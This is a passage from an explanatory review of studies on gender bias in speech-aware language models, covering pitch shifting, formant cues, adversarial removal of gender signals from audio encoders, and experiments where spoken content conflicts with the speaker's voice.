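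That still doesn't show that the original language model had the same bias. BASIS-Bench gave its transcripts to the audio-language models, whose training on speech may also have changed how they respond to text. In *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models*, Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025) gave six LLaMA-Omni models 449 questions from Spoken StereoSet in eight synthetic voices. They also gave the original language models the same questions as unnamed text.

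Men's and women's voices received nearly the same answers, with an overlap between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means identical. But speech changed the answers for both, compared with text. For a model that treats both genders alike, Choi and colleagues' score runs from −1 (always the feminine option) to 1 (always the masculine one). The smallest LLaMA-Omni2 model scored 0.62 with speech, while its original language model scored −0.29 with text. Four of the other five models also shifted toward the masculine option, and one shifted toward the feminine.

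Choi and colleagues attribute the shift to the speech encoder, Whisper, because all six models share it and the original language models lean in different directions. However, the six also share a general design and similar training, and they did not test a model with a different encoder. Whisper stayed fixed during training while the language models adapted to it, so the shift could have arisen in the language model. Their finding is also mostly an effect of the medium. It can coexist with gender stereotypes from the language model, so it doesn't contradict Ambilduke and colleagues' explanation of the gender gap.

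If the language model is the source of the bias, a small gap in the voice condition is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. Adding the stated gender to the recordings widened the gap in all eight models. Ambilduke and colleagues therefore argue that balanced answers may reflect a limited ability to adjust behaviour in response to the voice, rather than fairness. Voxtral classified most of the male voices as female, while Qwen3-Omni usually identified gender correctly and still had almost no gap.

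When a woman speaks to Qwen3-Omni without mentioning her gender, she gets nearly the same continuations as a man. This near-equality could disappear if she says "as a mother", if the application adds her profile to the prompt, or if the developer trains the next version to respond more closely to voices. A model that ignored gender even when the prompt stated it would protect her much better.

### Using both controls

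The unnamed transcript should differ from the named one only in the name. If the named version begins "Emily says:", the unnamed version should begin "Someone says:", since removing the whole phrase would also change the format. Running the unnamed version under both gender labels in the dataset is an easy check. If the results aren't mirror images, either the items for men and women differ or the answers vary between runs.

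Stating the speaker's gender adds a sentence to the prompt as well as information about gender, and either could change the model's response. To separate the two effects, a researcher can create another version of the prompt with a sentence that doesn't mention gender, such as "The speaker is an adult". It is better to test several ways of stating gender, because a model may respond differently to "The speaker is female" and "I'm a woman". According to *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), results about the same group can change with the choice of names and the way a prompt conveys group membership.

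The researcher should publish the number of refusals and of masculine, feminine and irrelevant answers for each gender and condition, because the gender gap can't be calculated from a single stereotype score. Before the experiment, the researcher should also decide which text version to subtract from the voice result, since that choice can determine whether the voice appears to amplify or reduce bias.

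## Changing only the voice: pitch shifts and removal of the gender signal

Researchers can keep the words the same and change only the voice, rather than changing the text with a name or gender label. This can show which features of the sound a model responds to. Two teams have tried to remove the gender gap, one by lowering the pitch of recordings and the other by retraining the part of the model that processes sound.

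### Four ways to vary a voice

The most natural method is to record different people reading the same words, as in most of the main experiment. These recordings contain everything that normally distinguishes men's speech from women's, but differences in pace, accent and microphone are hard to rule out.

Using synthetic voices removes background noise and differences in recording equipment. Two classifiers correctly identified the gender of Choi and colleagues' synthetic voices more than 99 percent of the time. But there are only eight of these voices, and they differ in more than gender.

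Voice conversion changes who seems to be speaking in an existing recording. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) uses it to let people experience how AI responds to the same words spoken with different accents and perceived genders. Because both versions come from one performance, they match more closely than recordings of two people, but they also share whatever the software fails to change. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a study that converted non-native Dutch speech to new voices. The accent stayed the same, so the recordings couldn't show what would happen if it changed. In a gender test, a man's intonation might survive in the same way, so the researcher has to check that listeners or a classifier identify the converted voice as a woman's. Converting both the male and female versions also helps, because both then contain the software's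 artefacts.

Voice conversion can target a single feature of a voice. In *Speak Your Mind*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025) made voices breathier or creakier while keeping the speaker recognisable, and found no significant effect on what models said when continuing the recordings. Choi and colleagues moved the voices in their study towards a gender-ambiguous average. The smallest LLaMA-Omni2 model's preference for masculine answers barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.64. This is weak evidence about the effect of gender, because the LLaMA-Omni models already gave men's and women's voices nearly the same answers, so there was almost no difference for the conversion to remove.

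Pitch shifting is simpler still. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A voice also has formants, resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish one vowel from another and tend to be lower in men. A program that shifts only the pitch leaves the formants as a cue to gender. One that shifts every frequency by the same factor moves the formants too, usually by the wrong amount. Software can also adjust pitch and formants separately to make a recording sound like someone of the other gender.

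### Eight pitch groups

Holtermann and colleagues sorted their 1,370 clips into eight equal groups by pitch. The lowest group runs from 84 to 104 Hz and the highest from 208 to 515 Hz. The upper end is far above normal adult speech, so the software probably misjudged the pitch of some clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-typed profession 49.9 percent of the time for the lowest group and 68.2 percent for the highest. All eight models chose female-typed terms significantly more often for the highest group, for both professions and adjectives.

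The researchers suggest that discrimination may "operate as a continuous function of pitch", in which case it would also affect men with high voices and women with low ones. Comparing only the lowest and highest pitch groups can't show that the effect is continuous. Half of the clips are of men, and half are below 156 Hz, where the fourth group ends. The lowest group is therefore probably almost all men and the highest almost all women. A model that distinguished men from women but otherwise ignored pitch would also show a large difference between these two groups.

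The table compares the pitch difference for professions with the gender difference. The log odds ratios for pitch are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Female-typed choices, lowest group | Female-typed choices, highest group | Log odds ratio, pitch groups | Log odds ratio, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.9% | 68.2% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.37 |
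| Qwen2-Audio | 46.9% | 56.6% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 45.0% | 51.5% | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| MERaLiON-1 | 47.8% | 53.3% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Voxtral | 61.1% | 65.2% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| MERaLiON-2 | 68.7% | 71.3% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference between men and women accounts for most of the difference between the pitch groups. The remaining difference is similar in every model, about 0.06 to 0.17, even in Voxtral and LLaMA-Omni2, which showed almost no gender bias and could hardly tell men from women when asked.

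One explanation is that all these models respond to pitch in a way that doesn't depend on recognising gender. Another is that the pitch groups contain different texts. Holtermann and colleagues matched the words between men and women, but sorting by pitch breaks that match. For example, most clips from a synthetic voice with a steady pitch could fall into one group, along with the texts they contain. Comparing low and high voices of the same gender reading the same texts would separate these explanations.

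### Lowering the high voices

Holtermann and colleagues then lowered the pitch of the highest group, which had a median of 219 Hz, in steps towards the lowest group's median of 99 Hz. They used 16 steps for open models and four for closed ones, and asked the adjective questions at each step. The share of female-typed adjectives fell fairly steadily. At the step that came closest to the low voices, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant in any model. The researchers conclude that pitch causes the stereotyped answers.

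The steady fall is stronger evidence than the disappearance of the difference, because the speakers and words stayed the same throughout, while the researchers chose the step that matched best. Gemini 2.5 Pro's original gap was 14.5 points. If the share fell by about 3.6 points at each of four steps, some step would always be within 1.8 points of the low voices, which is roughly the smallest difference the test could detect. With 16 steps, a match is even easier to find. LLaMA-Omni2 still had a two-point difference with a p-value of 0.017, which is no longer significant only after the correction for testing eight models. That correction reduces the risk of falsely claiming a difference, so it makes a match easier to claim.

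Choosing the step with half of the clips and testing it on the other half would avoid this problem, as would fixing the step in advance.

The pitch-shifting software itself also altered the models' choices, even when the shift was too small to hear. Holtermann and colleagues therefore passed the low voices through the software as well, to get a fair baseline. The table shows the percentage of female-typed adjectives before and after.

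| Model | Low voices, original | High voices, original | Low voices, processed | High voices, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 61.2 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.2 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 66.4 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 39.0 | 46.5 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| MERaLiON-1 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| MERaLiON-2 | 32.0 | 36.4 | 31.4 | 31.9 |
| Voxtral | 50.5 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
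| LLaMA-Omni2 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 67.0 |

Processing alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure for low voices by 9 points, more than the original gap of 7.9. Its figure for high voices was almost the same after lowering as in the original recordings. In Qwen2-Audio, processing moved the figure for low voices by 6.3 points, three times the original gap, and the lowered high voices received more female-typed adjectives than before. Holtermann and colleagues say that processing preserved the difference between high and low voices. If so, it also raised the figure for high voices, and lowering the pitch then brought it back down. But their tables don't give the figure for high voices after minimal processing, so readers can't calculate how much of the change came from pitch.

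The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro support the causal claim best. Minimal processing barely changed its answers about low voices, while lowering the high voices reduced the share of female-typed adjectives by 14 points. A large shift could still distort a recording much more than a tiny one does. Raising men's voices by the same amount would be a useful check, because the answers should move in the opposite direction if pitch is responsible, and there is no particular reason to expect that from distortion. Holtermann and colleagues only lowered high voices, and they didn't repeat the test with professions, where the bias was larger.

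### Pitch or formants?

Even a clear effect of the shift would not show that pitch is the cue, because the software lowered every frequency, including the formants. There is some evidence that formants matter more than pitch. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied speech translation models, which have to choose a gender when translating spoken sentences like "I have become a student" from English into Italian. They hid parts of the sound and measured how much each part affected the choice between masculine and feminine forms.

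The frequencies between 350 and 2,500 Hz, where the most important formants lie, had more influence than the pitch range of 80 to 350 Hz. Hiding between 1 and 20 percent of the most influential sound reversed the choice in 37 to 47 percent of cases. Pitch may still contribute, since nearly all of those reversals also involved hiding some of the pitch range. Conti and colleagues conclude that changing only the pitch would not be enough to neutralise a voice. They didn't test audio-language models, which may use sound differently.

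Their results also suggest why a partial pitch shift worked better than a full one. On average, the closest match came after about 81 percent of the reduction, at roughly 120 Hz instead of 99. In the translation models, the lower of the two influential formant regions lay at about 800 to 1,100 Hz for feminine forms and 500 to 900 Hz for masculine ones. Lowering a voice from 219 to 99 Hz more than halves every frequency, which would move the feminine range to about 360 to 500 Hz, below the masculine one. Holtermann and colleagues suspect that the unnatural sound affected the models, and recommend shifting the pitch while preserving other features.

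Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, gave every recording the same median pitch, 144 Hz. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy at identifying the speaker's gender fell from 99.9 to 66.2 percent. Pitch is therefore an important cue for this model, but not the only one. The adjustment removed only part of the gender signal, yet it caused a considerable drop of 4.4 to 5.7 points in the three tested models' scores on MMAU, a benchmark of questions about speech, music and other sounds.

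### Training the encoder to discard gender

Al Ali and colleagues therefore changed the models instead of the recordings. They retrained each model's audio encoder so that its output would no longer reveal the speaker's gender. The method, gradient reversal, is a variation on ordinary training. In ordinary training, a program calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect an error. The result is called the gradient, and the program uses it to adjust the weights so that the error shrinks. Gradient reversal works as follows:

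1. The researchers attach a small classifier to the encoder. It averages the vectors for a recording and predicts whether the speaker is a man or a woman.
2. The program adjusts the classifier's weights to make these predictions more accurate.
3. Before applying the same gradient to the encoder, the program multiplies it by a negative number, −α. The encoder's weights therefore change in the direction that makes the classifier less accurate.
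4. At the same time, the program trains the encoder on ordinary tasks such as transcription, so that it doesn't confuse the classifier by discarding everything.

The encoder's weights thus follow a combination of two gradients:

γ × gradient of the language error − α × gradient of the gender error

The numbers α and γ set how strongly the program removes gender and how strongly it protects other abilities. Al Ali and colleagues used 4,000 recordings with equal numbers of men and women, left the rest of the model unchanged and discarded the classifier afterwards.

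The bias test repeated the main experiment's choice between terms, using the same 970 recordings of real people. In the table, "gender removed" is the retrained model, and "distilled" is a later version meant to recognise gender without being influenced by it. The gender gap in masculine choices, in percentage points, is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Version | Gender identified correctly | Gender gap | Log odds ratio | MMAU score |
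|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Original | 81.5% | 10.0 | 0.40 | 42.1 |
| | Gender removed | 46.0% | 2.6 | 0.10 | 46.6 |
| | Distilled | 70.4% | 5.8 | 0.23 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Original | 99.9% | 6.0 | 0.24 | 75.0 |
| | Gender removed | 54.5% | 2.5 | 0.10 | 71.3 |
| | Distilled | 99.9% | 5.4 | 0.22 | 76.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | Original | 96.4% | 6.3 | 0.25 | 75.3 |
| | Gender removed | 50.8% | 4.3 | 0.18 | 73.5 |
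| | Distilled | 93.4% | 5.3 | 0.21 | 73.4 |

Using the original recordings, Al Ali and colleagues reproduce the stereotyping that Holtermann and colleagues found in Qwen2-Audio and also find it in two newer models. The replication isn't fully independent, because Anne Lauscher co-wrote both papers and both use the same recordings and questions. According to Al Ali and colleagues, Holtermann and colleagues released their code under the open-source MIT License.

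Retraining reduced the bias in all three models, most clearly in the two Qwen models. Nemotron's drop from 0.25 to 0.18 is less certain. With 23,280 answers per model, each log odds ratio would have a margin of error of about 0.05 if the answers were independent, and the real margin is larger because they aren't.

Al Ali and colleagues report no comparison with models trained on the same recordings without the reversal, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. The training data make this less likely because they come from SIFT-50M, a collection that contains stereotyped examples, including one that attributes a "nurturing and gentle tone" to the speaker's being female. They filtered out examples that mentioned gender before removing the gender signal, but data from such a collection would be more likely to increase bias than to reduce it.

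Retraining also made Nemotron describe both men and women in more feminine terms. Its masculine choices fell from 52.4 to 42.2 percent for men and from 46.1 to 37.9 percent for women. Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron gave shorter answers, probably because the training examples were brief. When asked to describe a voice, Qwen2-Audio and Nemotron used the wrong pronoun more often, while Qwen3-Omni avoided pronouns more often.

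### How much of the gender signal remained

None of the retrained models simply guessed, although a score near 50 percent looks like guessing. Nemotron declined to answer for 37.1 percent of the recordings and answered 80.8 percent of the rest correctly. It also used the correct pronoun in 72 percent of its descriptions. Qwen2-Audio declined less often and answered 64.5 percent of the rest correctly.

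Qwen3-Omni called 95.5 percent of the speakers female. With equal numbers of men and women, its accuracy would have been almost exactly 50 percent if its few "male" answers were random. Its actual accuracy was 54.5 percent, which is possible only if nearly all of the about 44 speakers it called male were men. The model answered "male" much less often than before, but it could still identify some of the men.

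Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg described a similar problem in text models in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They used adversarial training, which trains a network against a classifier. Afterwards, that classifier was right only about half of the time, but a new classifier trained on the same vectors did substantially better, so the training had not removed all the demographic information. Al Ali and colleagues measured gender detection by asking the model, which is an even less sensitive test, because a model may fail to identify a speaker's gender when asked, even though gender still affects its other answers. Training a new classifier on the encoder's output would show how much information about gender is left.

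They selected the models partly by the same measure. For each model, they tried 48 combinations of settings and saved four versions per combination. They kept the versions with gender detection below 60 percent and chose the one with the highest MMAU score. This favours versions that happen to be bad at detecting gender in these particular recordings.

### The distilled versions

A model that can't recognise gender is unsuitable for some purposes, such as describing a recording to someone who can't hear it. Al Ali and colleagues therefore used distillation to train another version of each model. This version learned to imitate the original model on ordinary audio tasks, and the version with gender removed on 34 prompts that invite stereotypes, such as asking what the speaker might be doing in a kindergarten.

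It worked only for Qwen2-Audio, whose log odds ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.23. The reductions for Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron, 0.02 and 0.04, could be chance. Al Ali and colleagues also picked these versions because they had the lowest bias among those that kept their other abilities. Most of the versions they trained were more biased than the original (86.3 percent for Qwen3-Omni and 83.8 percent for Nemotron). They blame the SIFT-50M data, which favor short, confident answers and may train a model to make assumptions instead of answering that something can't be determined.

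### Does better gender detection bring more bias?

Holtermann and colleagues argue that models become discriminatory as they learn to recognise gender, so benchmarks that reward gender detection encourage bias. In their experiment, models that identified gender correctly more than 80 percent of the time had larger log odds ratios than the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most biased, was right 99 percent of the time, while Voxtral was right 53.5 percent of the time and showed almost no bias. The comparison covers only seven models because GPT-4o Audio refused to state the speaker's gender.

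Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that gets no information about gender from a voice can't treat men and women differently. The least capable models therefore had to score near zero. But a model doesn't have to become more biased as it gets better at detecting gender. Of Al Ali and colleagues' three original models, Qwen2-Audio was the worst at identifying gender and had by far the largest bias.

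Ambilduke and colleagues used the same synthetic recordings in BASIS-Bench to test both detection and stereotyping. The last column shows the gap from their continuation task in percentage points.

| Model | Women identified correctly | Men identified correctly | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 100% | 100% | 6.7 |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 99.9% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 3.8 |
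| Step-Audio2 | 97.4% | 94.1% | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 95.2% | 85.5% | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.3% | 79.9% | 0.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 78.0% | 99.9% | 2.4 |
| Voxtral | 93.4% | 11.1% | −0.1 |

The correlation between average detection and the gap is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with eight models. The individual results are more informative. Audio Flamingo Next recognised almost every speaker's gender and had a gap of only one point, and the two Qwen models had practically no gap.

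Some models fail to use the speaker's gender even when they should. In BASIS-Bench, when Qwen3-Omni was instructed to adapt health advice to the speaker's voice, it chose the men's version for only 25.8 percent of the men's recordings, although it correctly identified 95.6 percent of the male voices in the combined health and product data.

The results for Qwen3-Omni are more evidence that the wording of the question matters. Its gap was 0.2 points when it chose a continuation in BASIS-Bench, but 6 points when Al Ali and colleagues asked it which term described the speaker. The recordings also differed, and Qwen3-Omni was worse at recognising the synthetic male voices in BASIS-Bench. This is unlikely to explain why the gap was so small there, because the model still identified about four in five of those voices.

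Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues' results were closer to Holtermann and colleagues' pattern. Of their four continuation models, only VAE-GSLM could reproduce different speakers' voices reasonably well. It was also the only one whose continuations made men and women seem systematically different in assertiveness and competence. But VAE-GSLM also differed from the other models in design and produced a continuation for only 53 percent of the prompts.

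Comparing different models can't establish whether bias depends on recognising gender, because models that recognise it well tend to differ from the others in size, training and much else. Changing detection within one model is a better test, and the results from the retrained encoders support Holtermann and colleagues: when Qwen2-Audio and Qwen3-Omni lost most of their ability to identify gender, they also lost most of their bias. Al Ali and colleagues' training runs produced 192 saved versions of each model. Measuring each version's bias and how well a new classifier can recover gender from its vectors would show whether bias declines gradually as the gender signal weakens or persists until very little of the signal is left.

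## When the words themselves suggest a gender

Changing only the voice works best when the words give no hint of the speaker's gender, but a topic such as nursery work or car repair can suggest a woman or a man. The topic can then change the gender gap even if the speaker never mentions their gender.

Suppose a model must classify a speaker as a childcare worker or a barber. The table gives invented percentages of "childcare worker" answers.

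| Topic | Woman's voice | Man's voice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a car | 50 | 31 | 19 |
| Missing a bus | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Working at a nursery | 69 | 50 | 19 |

Within each topic, the gap between women and men is 19 or 20 points. If the women in the sample talk about the nursery and the men about the car, it grows to 38 points. If they swap topics, the model answers "childcare worker" for 50 percent of each group and the gap disappears. The topic alone can also produce a gap that looks like a voice effect. A model that ignored voices but responded to topics just as strongly would answer "childcare worker" for 60 percent of the women talking about the nursery and 40 percent of the men talking about the car.

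Giving men and women the same words prevents these errors, but a strong topic can still hide the effect of the voice. In the table, the nursery multiplies the odds of "childcare worker" by 1.5. If it multiplied them by 20, the figures would be 97 percent for women and 93 percent for men, a gap of only 4 points. Holtermann and colleagues reduced this risk by using everyday speech with no specialised content, so their results don't show what happens when people talk about their work.

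In a crossed design, male and female voices each read masculine, neutral and feminine passages, so a researcher can measure the effect of the voice within each topic and the effect of the topic within each voice.

### Five models and 180 recordings

*Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test speech-to-speech models, which answer a recording with speech. A language model wrote first-person passages about occupations and activities that are more common among men or women, along with neutral ones. Other language models rated how stereotyped the passages were, and the researchers kept the strongest examples. This left ten masculine, ten neutral and ten feminine passages in each of English, Spanish and Mandarin. One male and one female synthetic voice read each language's passages, making 180 recordings.

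Synthetic voices can be expressive, so the male voice might have sounded softer when reading about a nursery. The researchers checked for this before testing any model. Two gender classifiers assigned the intended gender to all 180 recordings. Within each voice, the content had no clear effect on a combined measure of pitch, formants and classifier scores. One of nine more detailed tests showed a difference, in Spanish, but it was at most 0.007 on a scale where the male and female voices were about 13 apart.

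The models then had to listen to the voice and say in one word, "male" or "female", how the speaker sounded. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers when the words suggested the same gender as the voice (agree), no gender (neutral) or the other gender (clash).

| Model | Agree | Neutral | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin | Odds ratio per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
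| gpt-audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 | 24.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 | 1.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 3.3 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 3.4 |

Overall, gpt-audio misidentified the gender of 90 percent of the speakers whose words clashed with their voice and 2 percent of those whose words agreed with it. The average error rate for clashing recordings was about 58 percent for GLM-4-Voice, 42 percent for Gemini, 30 percent for Step-Audio-2 and 18 percent for Kimi-Audio. Kimi-Audio made no errors on these recordings in English or Spanish, so a model can follow a clear voice even when the topic is stereotyped. Each clash figure comes from at most 20 recordings, so one answer changes it by at least 5 percentage points.

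The odds ratio shows how much the topic matters when the voice stays the same. It comes from a logistic regression:

log odds of "female" = a + b × voice + c × topic

The topic variable rises by one from masculine to neutral and by one more from neutral to feminine, and the odds ratio for each step is e to the power of c. One step towards feminine content multiplied the odds of a "female" answer by 1.7 for GLM-4-Voice and 24.3 for Gemini. Going from masculine to feminine takes two steps, which multiplied the odds by about 3 for GLM-4-Voice and 590 for Gemini.

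A model can have a low odds ratio because its answers are nearly random, which weakens the apparent effect of both the topic and the voice. GLM-4-Voice had the lowest ratio, but it misidentified the gender of 48 percent of the speakers of neutral passages, so it was almost guessing.

### Was the voice heard and overridden?

Liu and colleagues argue that the models had the information from the voice but the words overrode it. They cite the low error rates of most models when the two cues agreed. This doesn't support their conclusion, because either cue gives the right answer in those recordings. A model that received only a transcript and always followed the stereotype would make no errors when the cues agreed and be wrong every time they clashed. The results for gpt-audio are close to this, with error rates of 2 percent when the cues agreed and 90 percent when they clashed.

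The neutral passages are a better test of whether a model uses the voice, because the words give no hint of gender. A model that ignored the voice would be wrong about half the time, even if it always gave the same answer. Gemini was wrong only 3 percent of the time, so it clearly could use the voice, and its errors on clashing recordings suggest that the words overrode it. With 29 percent errors, gpt-audio probably did better than chance, but it used the voice only weakly even when the words suggested no gender.

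The error rates also show how much the voice changed the answers. The share of "female" answers for female voices minus the share for male voices is

neutral passages: 100 − 2 × error rate

gendered passages: 100 − error rate when cues agree − error rate when they clash

| Model | Effect of voice, neutral passages | Effect of voice, gendered passages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio | 42 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 94 | 58 |
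| GLM-4-Voice | 4 | 6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 68 | 82 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 46 | 67 |

These figures are approximate because the researchers excluded unclear answers, up to 19 of 180 for one model. They are consistent with the words overriding the voice for Gemini, and partly for gpt-audio. GLM-4-Voice made almost no use of the voice with either gendered or neutral words, so there was little to override. For Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio-2, the voice mattered more when the words were gendered. A general preference for one answer could cause this, because words that suggest the other gender would offset that preference. Kimi-Audio's Mandarin errors may still come from the words overriding the voice, but the published figure for neutral words combines all three languages, so it can't confirm that.

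The difference between gpt-audio and Gemini comes almost entirely from the voice. On neutral passages, the odds of a correct answer were 71 to 29, or 2.4, for gpt-audio and 97 to 3, or 32, for Gemini. Dividing these by the odds ratio for the topic gives the expected odds when the words clash:

gpt-audio: 2.4 / 21.9 = 0.11, or 90 percent wrong

Gemini: 32 / 24.3 = 1.3, or 43 percent wrong

Both results are very close to the measured error rates. The topic influenced the two models about equally, but Gemini relied much more on the voice.

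The weak effect of the voice on gpt-audio, a version of GPT-4o, may come from OpenAI's safeguard against inferring gender identity from speech. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on real recordings, mostly from public lectures. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash identified the speaker's gender correctly in 94 percent of cases, and Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio 2 in about 95 percent. GPT-4o Audio refused in 63 percent of cases and was right in only 4 percent. The remaining third were probably evasive answers, since guessing would have been right more often.

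In Liu and colleagues' test, gpt-audio gave a usable answer for 169 of the 180 recordings. The safeguard may have reduced the model's use of the voice without causing it to refuse, leaving the words as its main evidence. The preference for written text over audio described earlier would not explain a reliance on the words here, because the words and the voice came from the same recording.

To test more directly whether the words override the voice, researchers could give each model only the transcripts and ask the same question, which would show what answer the words produce on their own. They could also train a probe to recover the speaker's gender from the model's internal vectors for recordings where the voice and words clash. If the probe succeeded where the model answered wrongly, that would show the information was available but the model didn't use it.

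### Pronouns, and the limits of a forced answer

In another task, the models had to summarise each passage in one sentence, calling the speaker "he" or "she". Half of the voices were female, so a model that followed the voice would use "she" about half the time, whatever the content. Among summaries with a gendered pronoun, gpt-audio used "she" in 8 percent of those for masculine passages, 22 percent for neutral ones and 52 percent for feminine ones. For Step-Audio-2, the figures were 26, 58 and 86 percent.

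Kimi-Audio tended to use "she" for everyone in English, although it had correctly identified every speaker's gender in the clashing English recordings. A model that can recognise a speaker's gender when told to listen for it may therefore ignore it in a different task, so it is risky to predict the model's behaviour in one task from its behaviour in the other.

Liu and colleagues also measured whether feminine content made the models' own voices sound more feminine. They found no reliable change, but three of the models can speak in only one voice, and the researchers kept the other two on a fixed setting. They rightly warn that an audit of the output voice alone would miss the errors in the models' answers.

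The experiment's main weakness is that it uses only one male and one female voice per language. In English, for instance, the measured effect of gender is the difference between two Azure voices, Andrew and Ava. The researchers also deliberately chose passages that are more stereotyped than most speech, so errors would probably be less common with ordinary topics.

The task also didn't offer "cannot tell" as an option, so the model had to guess. A wrong guess about gender can lead to a wrong pronoun in a caption or summary, but it doesn't show that the model would treat the speaker worse in a decision about a job or a loan.

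Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that a topic carries no information about the speaker's gender. The statistics they used to choose their topics show that it does. For example, a person describing nursery work is more likely to be a woman. A model could reasonably use that information if the voice were unclear. But the topic should make almost no difference when the voice is one that two classifiers never misjudged, and a man who works at a nursery has good reason to object if it does.

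Words that suggest a gender can weaken the voice cue, which matters when comparing voice with text. The figures for the effect of the voice, such as 42 and 8 for gpt-audio, are the multiplier in the formula for misread names (accuracy for men plus accuracy for women, minus 1), expressed as a percentage. If gpt-audio assumed the same genders when answering other questions, a true gender gap of 10 points would appear as about 4 points with neutral passages and less than 1 point with gendered ones. The words might interfere less with a clear name such as Emily, and the experiment would then show less bias with voices than with names simply because the words had overridden the voice. Kimi-Audio's pronouns are a reason to treat this calculation only as an illustration.

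### When the words are about someone else

The stereotype in the words can also concern people other than the speaker. *VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) adapts BBQ, a text benchmark in which a model reads a short story about people and answers a question that invites a stereotype. Half of the stories are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown", and the other half contain the answer. LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio received each story as speech in 16 synthetic voices, four for each combination of gender and accent (American or British), and the questions as text.

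To study the effect of the words, researchers averaged each model's bias over the voices and compared it with the bias of its underlying language model. Across 11 categories, such as religion and age, Qwen2-Audio's scores followed those of its text model closely, with correlations of about 0.84 for ambiguous stories and 0.85 for clear ones. For LLaMA-Omni, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.30. To study the effect of the voice, they kept the story the same and changed the speaker. In the gender identity category, switching between women's and men's voices changed LLaMA-Omni's bias score for clear stories by 4 percentage points and Qwen2-Audio's by 0.1.

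Choi and colleagues had expected the reverse, because Qwen2-Audio's encoder was trained together with the rest of the model and LLaMA-Omni's was not. They now suggest that Qwen2-Audio's design dilutes information about the speaker, but that is hard to reconcile with other results. Qwen2-Audio correctly identified the gender of 95 percent of speakers in Wang and colleagues' test and gave clearly stereotyped answers to voices in the main experiment. A simpler explanation is that the person reading a VoiceBBQ story isn't one of its characters, so the voice is irrelevant to the question.

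LLaMA-Omni's sensitivity to the voice is also less certain than it looks. It answered only 56 percent of the clear gender identity questions correctly, compared with 82 percent for Qwen2-Audio, so some of the variation may come from poor comprehension. Its largest change, 7.3 points in a category that combines race and class, seems to contain an error. The published accuracy is 63 percent for women's voices and 38 percent for men's, but 62 percent overall, which is impossible if both groups have the same number of recordings.

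VoiceBBQ separates content from acoustics but doesn't cross them as Liu and colleagues did, because its words never match or conflict with the speaker's own gender. Ambilduke and colleagues make the related criticism that the stereotypes in this kind of test are mainly in the words. VoiceBBQ provides good evidence about how much bias an audio-language model inherits from its text model, but weaker evidence about bias towards the person speaking.

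Research on spoken content began slightly earlier. *Listen and Speak Fairly* (2024) introduced a toolkit with four tasks: translation, working out whom a pronoun refers to, continuing a sentence, and answering questions. It compared three early speech models with cascades. On the harder pronoun questions, the text model Qwen scored 9.5 points higher when the right answer fitted a gender stereotype than when it didn't. For Qwen-Audio-Chat, which was built on Qwen, the difference was 2 points.

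A small difference can also mean that a model failed at the task. SALMONN 7B's scores differed by only 1.5 points between the two cases because it scored below 3 percent in both. The toolkit used both male and female voices but averaged the results across them, and *Listen and Speak Fairly* left bias related to the speaker's identity to future research.

### Turning off the audio in speech translation

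Speech translation gives a clearer example of a voice overriding a model's default gender choice. In their study of pitch and formants, Conti and colleagues also measured which gender their models were more likely to produce without any sound, such as "diventato" (masculine) or "diventata" (feminine) for "become" in Italian. They replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder, which produces the translation, could use only the words it had already produced.

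In their more accurate model, the decoder without the sound gave the masculine form an average probability of 74 to 81 percent, depending on the target language. That was higher than the masculine share of the training data, 68 to 71 percent. With the sound restored, the model often produced the form that the decoder alone had rated less likely. Of the 197 feminine forms it produced in Spanish, 145 were in cases where the decoder alone had given the masculine form a higher probability. In one Italian example, the masculine form had a probability of 85 percent without the sound, and the feminine form had a probability of 99 percent with it.

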